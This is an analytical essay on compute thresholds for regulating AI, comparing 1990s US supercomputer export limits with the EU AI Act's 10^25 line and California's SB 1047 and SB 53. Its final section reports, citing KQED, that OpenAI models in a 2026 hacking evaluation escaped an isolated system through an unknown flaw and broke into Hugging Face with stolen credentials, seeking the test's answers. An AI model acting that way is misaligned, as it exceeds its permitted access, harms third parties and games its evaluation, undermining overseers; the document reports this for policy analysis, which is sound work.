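| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Machines up to 6,500 had become uncontrollable |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Follow-up to the 1999 review |
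| August 2000 | 28,000 | Continuing advances in the industry |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | No meaningful standard for control remained |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New 32-processor servers would soon be common |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new unit) | Better formula, wide availability abroad |

The 28,000 level appears in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), and McLoughlin and Fergusson give the levels for October 1995, February 2000 and January 2001. The 190,000 level and the count of seven increases come from *Export Controls* (2002), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress.

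The increases came in bursts. After the 1995 announcement, the limits did not change for almost four years, although Goodman and colleagues had advised a review at least once a year. Then the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in two and a half years.

McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1995 limits had still been in force, an American company would have needed a licence to sell an ordinary office computer to the Chinese army, and often to a Chinese shop.

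### The lower bound of controllability

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to choose the number that other people could check and repeat. They argued that an export limit makes sense only under three conditions. Important military problems must require fast computers, hostile countries must have the skill to use them, and governments and sellers must be able to keep track of the machines. A workable limit therefore has to satisfy

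lower bound of controllability < limit < speed that the uses of concern need

Below the lower bound, machines are so cheap, small and numerous that nobody can keep them from a determined buyer. If a country of concern can build faster machines itself, the lower bound is the speed of its best machine. A limit above the speed required for the uses it is meant to prevent is enforceable but pointless, since it allows the export of computers fast enough for those uses.

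The study lists the features that make a computer hard to track. A large liquid-cooled machine that its maker installs and services is easy to find, while one that fits in an office rack can be moved without anyone noticing. Manufacturers told the researchers that they would start to lose track at between 200 and several thousand units. When dealers handle the sales, no single company sees where each machine ends up. Many university and corporate departments can afford a computer priced below about half a million dollars. Owners also resell old machines after a few years.

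Upgrades were a particular problem because a buyer could order a small server below the limit and later add processor boards without telling the manufacturer. The Silicon Graphics Challenge took up to 36 processors and the Cray CS6400 up to 64. A full configuration might cost over a million dollars and the smallest version a few hundred thousand or less, so the main obstacle to upgrading was money.

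Since a second-hand market takes time to develop, the researchers counted a machine as uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped. That put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of weapons research uses needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 was therefore still possible in 1995, but on this forecast the lower bound would pass 7,000 within about two years.

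Better software also narrowed the range. Goodman and colleagues observed that the speed needed for a given task tends to fall as algorithms improve. Cheaper chips and better algorithms narrow the range for a training cap in the same way. New and more demanding military uses could widen the range again, but they did not bring older uses back within it. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter, for example, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, well below the lower bound by 1995.

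By this framework, the civilian limit of 7,000 that President Clinton announced in October 1995 was sensible, because the first group of weapons uses began at that level. The military limit of 2,000 was too low. It was below the lower bound from the start, so it covered machines that the government's own consultants thought nobody could control.

The follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls still viable but much weaker. High-performance computers had many military uses, but it had become difficult to find one that was extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and possible only on a computer that governments could still control. When the Bureau of Export Administration released the study, it noted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available by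 1997, as predicted in 1995.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

Buyers can get around a limit on each machine's speed by linking several slower ones. In 1995 anyone could connect workstations over an ordinary office network and use free software to divide up the work. Goodman and colleagues accepted that such clusters were uncontrollable but mostly left them out of their calculation. The networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a proper parallel computer, so clusters did well only on problems that split into nearly independent parts.

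India had already built its own supercomputers from parts sold on the open market. Its weather bureau had a Cray, but safeguards kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by these conditions and by the price of foreign machines, Indian engineers developed the Param 8600, which used 64 commercially available processors. They introduced it in 1992 and went on to install more than 30 Param systems in India and abroad.

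American officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that clustering had made it impossible to control high-performance computers effectively. A Defense Department analysis from the previous October had concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine, and GAO added that clusters were harder to run than to build. The combined theoretical performance of sixteen of the faster desktops of 2004 reached the 190,000 MTOPS limit, but linked desktops would have been slower than that on many problems.

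For AI, that dispute is over, because clusters are the standard tool for training large models.

### The Apple "supercomputer" of 1999

By 1999 consumer products were about to pass the 2,000 MTOPS limit. On 1 July White House officials told reporters that a laptop above that speed would be on sale by autumn for a few thousand dollars. In a written explanation, the White House said the security agencies had found no definite speed at which computers become militarily useful. The New York Times (1999) pointed out that nobody could stop a fast personal computer sold to a Chinese civilian from reaching the army.

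The civilian limit went up in August. The military limit did not rise until 23 January 2000, because a November 1997 law required a report to Congress and a 180-day delay. Apple launched its Power Mac G4 during the delay. Steve Jobs, who ran the company, announced that the government classed it as a supercomputer and that "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide" (quoted in Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*). Apple then made a television advertisement showing tanks surrounding the computer.

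Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), civilian customers in China or Russia could buy computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. If the computer was faster than 2,000 MTOPS, the seller first had to notify the government. A 1997 law gave several departments ten days to object, and if any did, the seller needed a licence. Sales to military customers needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. Only Tier 4 countries faced something close to a ban, which also covered far slower computers.

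It's also unclear how far the G4 exceeded the limit. *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*, from Tom's Hardware, repeats a rating of 0.8 to 3.2 gigaflops for the slowest model, but gigaflops aren't the same as MTOPS. If the machine was between 2,000 and 6,500 MTOPS, as the story implies, Apple could sell it to civilian customers in Tier 3 without notice from late January 2000.

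Apple exaggerated, but the episode shows how quickly a limit can go out of date. The limit announced in 1995 applied to a desktop computer four years later. The government anticipated this and announced a remedy before the G4 was on sale, but the legal delay kept the old limit in force for months.

### Licences, inspections and audits

Raising the limits kept the number of licence applications down. In testimony to Congress in 1998, GAO reported that applications for these computers fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997, and approvals from 395 to 42. In 2001, exporters filed 16 applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the Commerce Department approved all but one. Throughout this period, more people could afford a computer of any given speed, but the government kept raising the limits above the speeds they could afford.

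The inspection rules come closer to a fixed cap. The 1997 law required officials to check where each computer above 2,000 MTOPS had gone after its sale to a Tier 3 country, and that threshold did not change until January 2000. China allowed no such visits until 1998 and dictated their schedule after that. By January 2002, more than 700 checks there were outstanding. A Commerce official testified that China had refused access to some advanced machines with possible military uses, and that the backlog also included computers no longer advanced enough to need controls. Those computers were on the list because the old threshold had covered them.

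Some computers did reach weapons laboratories. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe 16 IBM machines that Russia reportedly obtained by evading the licence rules and installed at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons institute of the Chinese army, and the machine came back to the United States that November. The 1996 rules had made exporters responsible for much of the customer screening. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 audit, found that the information exporters submitted was incomplete.

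GAO most sharply criticized how the government chose its thresholds. The 1997 law required the President to report on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security before raising the notification threshold. In 1998, GAO found that the Stanford study had offered too little evidence for calling machines uncontrollable, and that Tier 3 countries couldn't freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. In early 2000, GAO complained that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", although the case for higher limits depended on both terms.

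The 2002 increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, had the weakest justification. It began with a letter from an industry coalition. The President's report named ten companies that would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, but GAO asked all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had done no formal study of foreign supply because industry had made its case informally. Defense officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and the limits of enforcement, not military uses. Yet computers at or below that speed met 98% of the Defense Department's own needs, and a 2001 government report had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers.

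GAO clearly showed that the administration acted on poor evidence and probably too early, but not that a lower limit would have held for long. If the administration was right about what it could control, the lower bound had risen above the computing power needed for nearly every military use, and no limit was workable under the Stanford framework. President Clinton had reached that conclusion in January 2001 and called for an end to the controls, but the 1997 law kept them in force.

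MTOPS was also a poor measure because it ignored memory and the connections between processors, and three expert reviews in 2000 and 2001 recommended dropping it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with weighted teraflops, which count trillions of operations per second and give more weight to vector machines, a specialised type of supercomputer. According to GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences since the 2002 increase would no longer need them. The change of unit in effect raised the threshold again, and the agencies could not document how they had chosen the new level of 0.75 weighted teraflops.

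### From machine speed to training runs

A training cap limits what people do with computers, whereas the export rule limited which computers they could buy. The cap closes the loophole for clusters, at least on paper, because a company that links a thousand small machines and trains past the cap has broken the law. But a cap is harder to check, because nobody can read the total operations of a training run off the hardware the way an official could read an MTOPS rating off a specification sheet before a computer left the country.

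A violator also gains more from accepting slower computation under a cap on AI training than under the export limits. Many military uses of supercomputers had deadlines. A missile defence system has to respond in seconds, and breaking a code a week late may be useless, so a slow computer often could not replace a fast one. A model that takes two years to train may lag behind its rivals, but it can still be dangerous.

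A national cap would be easier to enforce than the export limits, because a government can send inspectors into data centres on its own territory, whereas American inspectors needed China's permission to look at a computer in China. The 700 missing checks are therefore weak evidence about a purely national cap. They are more relevant to a treaty, under which each country would again depend on the others to let inspectors in. A national cap would still not limit training in countries that haven't adopted one.

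The Stanford framework gives a rough estimate of how long a cap could last. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in a year takes about 8,000 H100s, which cost about $208 million at the 2025 price of $26,000 each. Goodman and colleagues thought a computer came within reach of ordinary departments at half a million dollars. If a dollar buys 40% more operations each year, as in the cost formula, the hardware for that run would fall to half a million dollars in about 18 years, ignoring inflation. The hardware for 10^25 operations would take 11 years to reach that price, and the hardware for 10^24 about four.

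These dates assume that people have to buy or hide the cluster as a whole. Goodman and colleagues warned that a collection of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable part. If AI chips circulate freely in small lots, somebody could assemble a cluster long before its total price falls to an ordinary level. This is one reason some proposed bans would require chips to be registered.

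Export limits and training caps also both invite pressure from industry. Computer makers proposed the 12,300 MTOPS limit of 1999, according to The New York Times, and prompted the 2002 increase, even though sales of such fast machines to the affected countries were small. A training cap would restrict the main business of some very large companies in their home market, so they would probably push harder than the computer makers did.

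The most important difference between the export limits and a training cap is their purpose. In 2006 the administration said its new limit would maintain a technological lead by controlling only the most advanced machines. A lead is relative, so a government can raise the limit as everyone's computers improve and still stay ahead of its rivals. Supporters of a training cap usually argue that models above a certain ability are dangerous no matter who builds them, so repeated increases like those in the MTOPS limits would defeat the cap's purpose.

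## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The European Union set its threshold for AI training at 10^25 operations in 2023 and has not changed it since, whereas the United States raised its export limit on computers seven times in eight years. Four known models were above the EU threshold at the end of 2023, and about 33 were by mid-2025. By then, France, Germany and several of the Commission's own outside experts wanted a higher threshold.

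### What Article 51 does

The 10^25 threshold appears in Article 51 of the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The article defines a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties such as testing and incident reports. A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it has such capabilities, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can then try to show that the presumption is wrong.

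The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of outside experts. A developer below the line may therefore still come under the rules, though nothing automatically brings its model to the Commission's attention.

Article 51 does not ban any training runs, but the Commission has power over the resulting models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

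The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a piece of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states block it. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and better hardware efficiency as examples of what might make a change necessary.

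The article doesn't specify whether the line should rise or fall, and its two examples seem to support opposite changes. Better algorithms let a smaller run reach a given ability, which is a reason to lower the line. Better hardware lets the leaders do larger runs, which is a reason to raise it. But the class is for models that match the most advanced ones. If every developer gets the better algorithms, the models that match the leaders' will still mostly be those trained with nearly as much compute. On that reading, the line should rise as the largest runs grow. If a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, its line would have to fall as algorithms improved. Much of the argument about the European number comes from people having different aims for it.

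### Eighteen months of requests

France wanted the Commission to update the threshold before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July, Germany also wanted an update. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that both governments wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission planned to brief member states in September. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

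The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the duties. The outside experts who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* warned more bluntly that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They told the Commission to use the tools it had, and suggested a new threshold, a quick procedure for contesting the presumption, and criteria based on what models can do.

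The Commission has not updated the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it still hadn't committed to an update in April 2026. Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act that July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but in September the Future of Life Institute's online copy of Article 51 still showed 10^25. The enforcement powers therefore took effect with the original threshold in place.

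The regulator is also small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The drafters of the code had backed a call for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

### Which operations to count

The study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, recommends raising the line to 10^26 operations and reviewing it twice a year. The recommendation isn't the Commission's position. Much of the study deals with the more basic problem that two people can honestly count the operations in the same training run and get different totals.

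Their rule is to count all computation that directly contributes to the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it updates those parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, shows why the second question matters. Searching through possible continuations to find a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training the network on that move took only about 10^11. A regulator that counted only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. Language models now also learn partly from their own attempts at problems, so the question applies to them too.

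Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for another model, because it resembles ordinary text and its origin is hard to trace. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model. The Commission's guidelines include such data when it is private.

They also want developers to calculate the total from both the model's design and the hardware, and to report the geometric mean. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the tenfold steps between thresholds, but it can decide a borderline case. If the design gives 8 × 10^24 operations and the hardware records give 1.2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 line.

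Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest part when a developer builds a model from several trained ones, which would be dangerous in a cap. If a developer trained ten models with 10^25 operations each and used them as the starting parts of one larger model, the total would be counted as 10^25 instead of 10^26. They accept that developers could hide operations this way, but saw no sign that anyone was doing so. The regulator would lose some notifications if the rule applied to a trigger threshold, whereas applying it to a cap would permit a tenfold breach.

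### The forecast for 2028

Kumar and Manning estimated how many models will cross lines like the European one. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if, for instance, researchers have cited it more than 1,000 times or its training cost over $1 million. The database had about 450 models with known or estimated training compute. They fitted their forecast to the 296 from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the database lags by some months.

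The projection starts from the total computing that the world devotes to AI and assumes it grows about 4.1-fold a year. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis predicted 3.4-fold growth for all AI work. The assumed rate is an average of the two that gives the lower figure three times the weight. The projection then assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.

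Kumar and Manning next divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, models in one size class received roughly ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth as large. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of all training compute. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues and that the largest run uses between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Their program fills each size class with models until the compute runs out. They ran it 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range.

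The table gives the median and, in brackets, the 90% interval. The middle columns are running totals, while the last column counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 by year's end | Above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
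| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above 10^26 operations follows the number above 10^25 with a delay of almost exactly two years. If the Commission raised its line tenfold, its caseload would therefore fall to the level of two years earlier, then grow back within another two years. The same forecast puts 24 models above the line that Erben and colleagues recommend by the end of 2026, more than the 10 to 20 they want regulators to single out.

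### How good is the forecast?

The forecast has done well so far, though only over a short period. Epoch counted about 30 models in April 2025 and 33 on its mid-2025 list. The midpoint between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. The mid-2025 list is the most recent full count, so the forecast's much larger numbers for 2026 and later remain untested.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% interval. Because they had used the same years to set up the method, this supports it less than a test on other years would. Projections also depend heavily on their assumptions, as shown by one from Erben and colleagues that ranges from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 operations across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

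A bigger worry is that the database misses many models far below the frontier, so Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be too low. They forecast that a few models will pass 10^28 operations by the end of 2028. A model trained with 10^25 would then have used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models and could easily go unrecorded. If cheap compute brings in hundreds of minor developers, their models would appear at this level, and the forecast would largely miss them.

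Falling prices explain only part of the rise. The analysis behind the 3.4-fold figure assumes that each year the number of AI chips grows 1.35-fold, each chip gets 1.65 times better, and the share of their capacity used for AI work grows 1.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about two fifths of that growth. Better chips may also cost more, so the falling price of operations probably accounts for even less.

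The 33 models on Epoch's list came from only 12 developers, some of them Chinese companies that may never sell in Europe. The code's assumption of 5 to 15 companies therefore still held in mid-2025. The Commission's immediate problem was that the same companies were releasing more models.

### A line that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could identify the largest existing model every three months and apply extra duties to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. The last column of the table shows how many models such a rule would catch. The number is high in 2024, when the largest model was small relative to the year's total compute, and then stays at 14 to 16 a year.

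The steadiness comes from the way the method divides up compute. Suppose the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute, models within a factor of ten of it take 90%, and the sizes of those models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their average size is then 0.39 times that of the largest, because (1 − 0.1) / ln 10 = 0.39. Dividing the compute they use by their average size gives

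number of models ≈ 0.9 / (0.39 × s)

The total amount of compute doesn't appear in the formula. If total compute grows fourfold, the largest run and the line do too, so the number of models above the line doesn't change. With s at 16%, the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives about 14 models, close to the simulation's result.

The same reasoning explains how the number of models above a fixed line grows. About 15 new models a year fall within each factor of ten in size, and the frontier moves up by a little over half a factor of ten each year, so each year adds eight or nine more models above the line than the year before. The medians imply 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years. The total grows roughly with the square of time, which is faster than linear but slower than exponential, as Kumar and Manning found.

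The steady count depends on s staying roughly constant. If more companies train at the largest scale and s falls to 5%, the formula gives 46 models a year, and a moving line would also overwhelm the regulator with models.

Erben and colleagues also argue that a moving line would make it hard for developers to plan, because they wouldn't know where it was until someone else's training run had set it. A leading company could time the disclosure of its largest run to influence the line. If a company trained a model ten times larger than any before it, most of its rivals would be released from their duties even though their models were no safer. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether the danger comes from a model's position relative to the frontier or from its absolute scale. A moving line makes sense only if the danger comes from relative position.

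### The argument for raising it

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argues that thresholds of this kind fail whether or not the regulator raises them. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold starts to cover small firms, but raising it exempts capable models.

If a dollar buys 40% more operations each year, a company with $2.6 million will be able to cross the line in five years. It would have the same basic duties as Google, though the code allows simpler compliance for small firms. So far, most developers above the line have been very large companies.

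The European line would cover the original GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 is stronger on most standard benchmarks. A line at 10^26 operations would exclude both, along with Llama 3.1-405B and probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Heim and Koessler, and the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, answer that the line is only a first filter and that regulators can update its level. This is a good answer for models that the filter catches by mistake. The developer shows that the model is nowhere near the frontier, the Commission agrees, and both sides waste some effort. But the procedure has to be quick, as the code's drafters asked. If the forecast is right, the Commission's 36 evaluators could have 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, or about two each. Not all of them will be on sale in Europe, but a thorough evaluation of one frontier model could occupy a whole team.

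A second check works less well for dangerous models that fall below the line, because they may never reach it. The Commission can designate such a model, but it first has to find out that the model is dangerous. By then the developer may have released the parameters for anyone to download, and the Commission can't recall them.

Raising the line is therefore safe only if the models it would newly exempt are harmless. Erben and colleagues argue that previous-generation models above 10^25 probably pose no systemic risk, and they would treat repeated evaluations that find little risk as a reason to raise the line. That is reasonable for GPT-4, which people have used for years. But a line at 10^26 would also exempt every future model below it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, one operation in 2026 achieves as much as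 27 did in 2023. A model just under 10^26 today would then have 270 times the effective compute of one just under 10^25 in 2023, when the negotiators chose the line.

Some evidence suggests that even models below the present line deserve attention. GLM-5.3, the downloadable model that trailed the best closed models by only six to seven months on hacking tests, may be an example. Its predecessor, GLM-5, was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. If GLM-5.3 is of similar size, a model can get close to the frontier in a dangerous skill without triggering the presumption.

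The regulator can know who is training what without doing 165 full reviews. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models, together with more staff. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes in *Advanced AI technical state of play* that the Commission add a higher tier for severe risks. The Commission could keep a short notification at 10^25 and reserve full evaluations for larger models and for any smaller one that does surprisingly well on tests. That looks better than moving the line to 10^26, because notifications take little work and the Commission can't easily reconstruct the information later.

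### Why the argument doesn't carry over to a cap

Raising the Commission's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would not change how large a training run can be, and the leading developers already train above both numbers. If 10^25 were a cap, the same change would make the largest legal run ten times larger.

The evidence for the change would also be worse. Regulators can test existing models above a trigger threshold and relax the rules if those models turn out to be harmless. Under a cap that everyone obeyed from the start, no such models would exist. A developer couldn't contest the cap by showing that its model is weak, because it would need permission before training it. It would have to argue from smaller models, and nobody can predict individual abilities from those with much confidence.

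A line tied to the largest run doesn't work as a cap either. If it were set at a tenth of the largest run so far, it would stay fixed from the day it took effect, since nobody could legally train anything bigger. A line at twice the largest run would double every time a developer used the full allowance.

Erben and colleagues call lowering the threshold a last resort, mainly because a lower threshold would cover many old models that don't need attention. That objection is weaker for a cap, because a cap applies to future training and lowering it wouldn't affect those models.

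## California's line at 10^26 operations and the bid to lower it

California's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times as high as Europe's, and in 2026 the state faced pressure to lower it. California has also tried two ways of sparing small developers. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have exempted any training run that cost less than $100 million. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, uses the developer's revenue instead. Both bills start from 10^26 operations, but as compute gets cheaper, runs of that size would eventually cost less than $100 million and escape SB 1047, while SB 53 would still cover them.

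### The cost test in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, if those operations cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

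Using market prices fixes one weakness of a dollar limit. Google gets its own chips cheaply, but it would have had to value a run at what a renter pays, so it couldn't have trained a larger model than its rivals before the law applied. But market prices still fall. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million today, and at the 40% yearly gain used in the cost formula, the cost drops below $100 million in about a year. After that, only the dollar test matters, and the smallest run the bill would cover grows by 40% a year.

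| Years from now | Cost of a 10^26 run | Smallest run under SB 1047 (FLOP) | Smallest run under SB 53 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | $99 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 5 | $26 million | 3.9 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 10 | $4.8 million | 2.1 × 10^27 | 10^26 |

The table leaves out inflation, which would raise the SB 1047 column a little. It also assumes the agency does not change the number of operations. The agency could have raised that number, but lowering it would have had no effect once the dollar test was the stricter of the two.

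Rents don't fall as smoothly as the formula assumes, so whether a developer had to comply could have depended on when it started a run near the line. At the Commission's 50% utilisation, a run of 10^26 takes about 56 million chip-hours, so it costs more than $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than $1.80 an hour. SemiAnalysis' price for one-year contracts was $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 the following March. At those prices, a developer would have valued the run at $94 million if it started in October, with no obligations to the state, but at $131 million if it started in March, when it would have had to comply.

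The cost test was meant to guarantee that no small firm would ever have to comply, and it did. It also makes some sense if only the most advanced models are worth watching, because the leading developers spend more each year. But a model trained with 10^26 operations doesn't become safer when the price of training it falls to $5 million, and by then many more people can afford to train one.

Newsom also objected to a law aimed only at the most expensive models. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security".

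### The revenue test in SB 53

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. The law has no cost test. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Department of Technology lists these definitions on its page requesting comments on them.

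Most of the duties fall on large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. For example, they must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Small frontier developers have lighter duties, but they must publish a transparency report before they deploy a model. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* reports that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, added this requirement because Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored small developers.

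Suppose that in ten years a start-up with $50 million in revenue spends $4.8 million to train a model with 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have placed no duties on it. Under SB 53, the start-up would have to publish the transparency report and tell the state about serious incidents, but it would not have the heavier duties. Google would have all of SB 53's duties if it did the same training run at the same price.

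As compute gets cheaper, SB 53 still covers every developer it covered before, and it adds small developers to its lower tier. Each one requires little effort from the state and leaves a public record of what it has trained. This arrangement suits cheap compute better than a threshold that rises whenever chips improve.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of who can afford the heavier duties. It includes money from outside AI, so a carmaker that trained one such model would count as large. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had hardly any customers would count as small, although it could easily pay for a safety team. The test also uses last year's revenue, which can be out of date because AI companies can grow several-fold in a year.

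### Who can move the line

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have made the law's scope much easier to change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a July version that let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, so that the law could keep up with the technology. The state's expert report on frontier AI had recommended a power of this kind, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The final law doesn't give the Attorney General that power.

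The law requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and to recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The recommendations go to the Legislature, which can ignore them. California needs a new statute each time it changes its threshold, while the European Commission can change its own with a delegated act.

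The review clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and to adopt a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. The department should also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify.

Counting operations fits those preferences better than testing what a model can do, because testing is possible only after the developer has trained at least part of the model. SB 1047's cost test would have fitted them less well, because the developer itself assessed the market price. But the clause also says that the definition should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a simple numerical threshold can't guarantee that for long.

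The department was also unlucky that its public comment period closed on 1 June 2026, before the best-known argument for a lower line and the evidence behind it came out.

One argument for leaving the decision to legislators is that an administration with wide discretion can change a threshold because of an industry letter, as the United States' export limits on computers show. But legislators are slow. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The price of any given training run could halve in those two years.

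### The break-in at Hugging Face

Pressure on the law grew in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED, citing OpenAI's account, reports that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined the models to an isolated system. Their only way out was an internal service that fetched software from public libraries.

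The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might be storing the answers to the test. They broke in with the help of stolen credentials, taking more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

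SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. KQED reports that OpenAI did not have to report this incident, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The statute defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

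Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a different explanation in December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he blamed the reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations for leaving the incident outside the rules. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), however, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold for reporting.

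These explanations can all be right, because an incident has to meet two conditions. The model must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and the harm must be serious enough. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's models exceeded that number. The break-in almost certainly didn't cause enough harm, since nobody has reported a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage.

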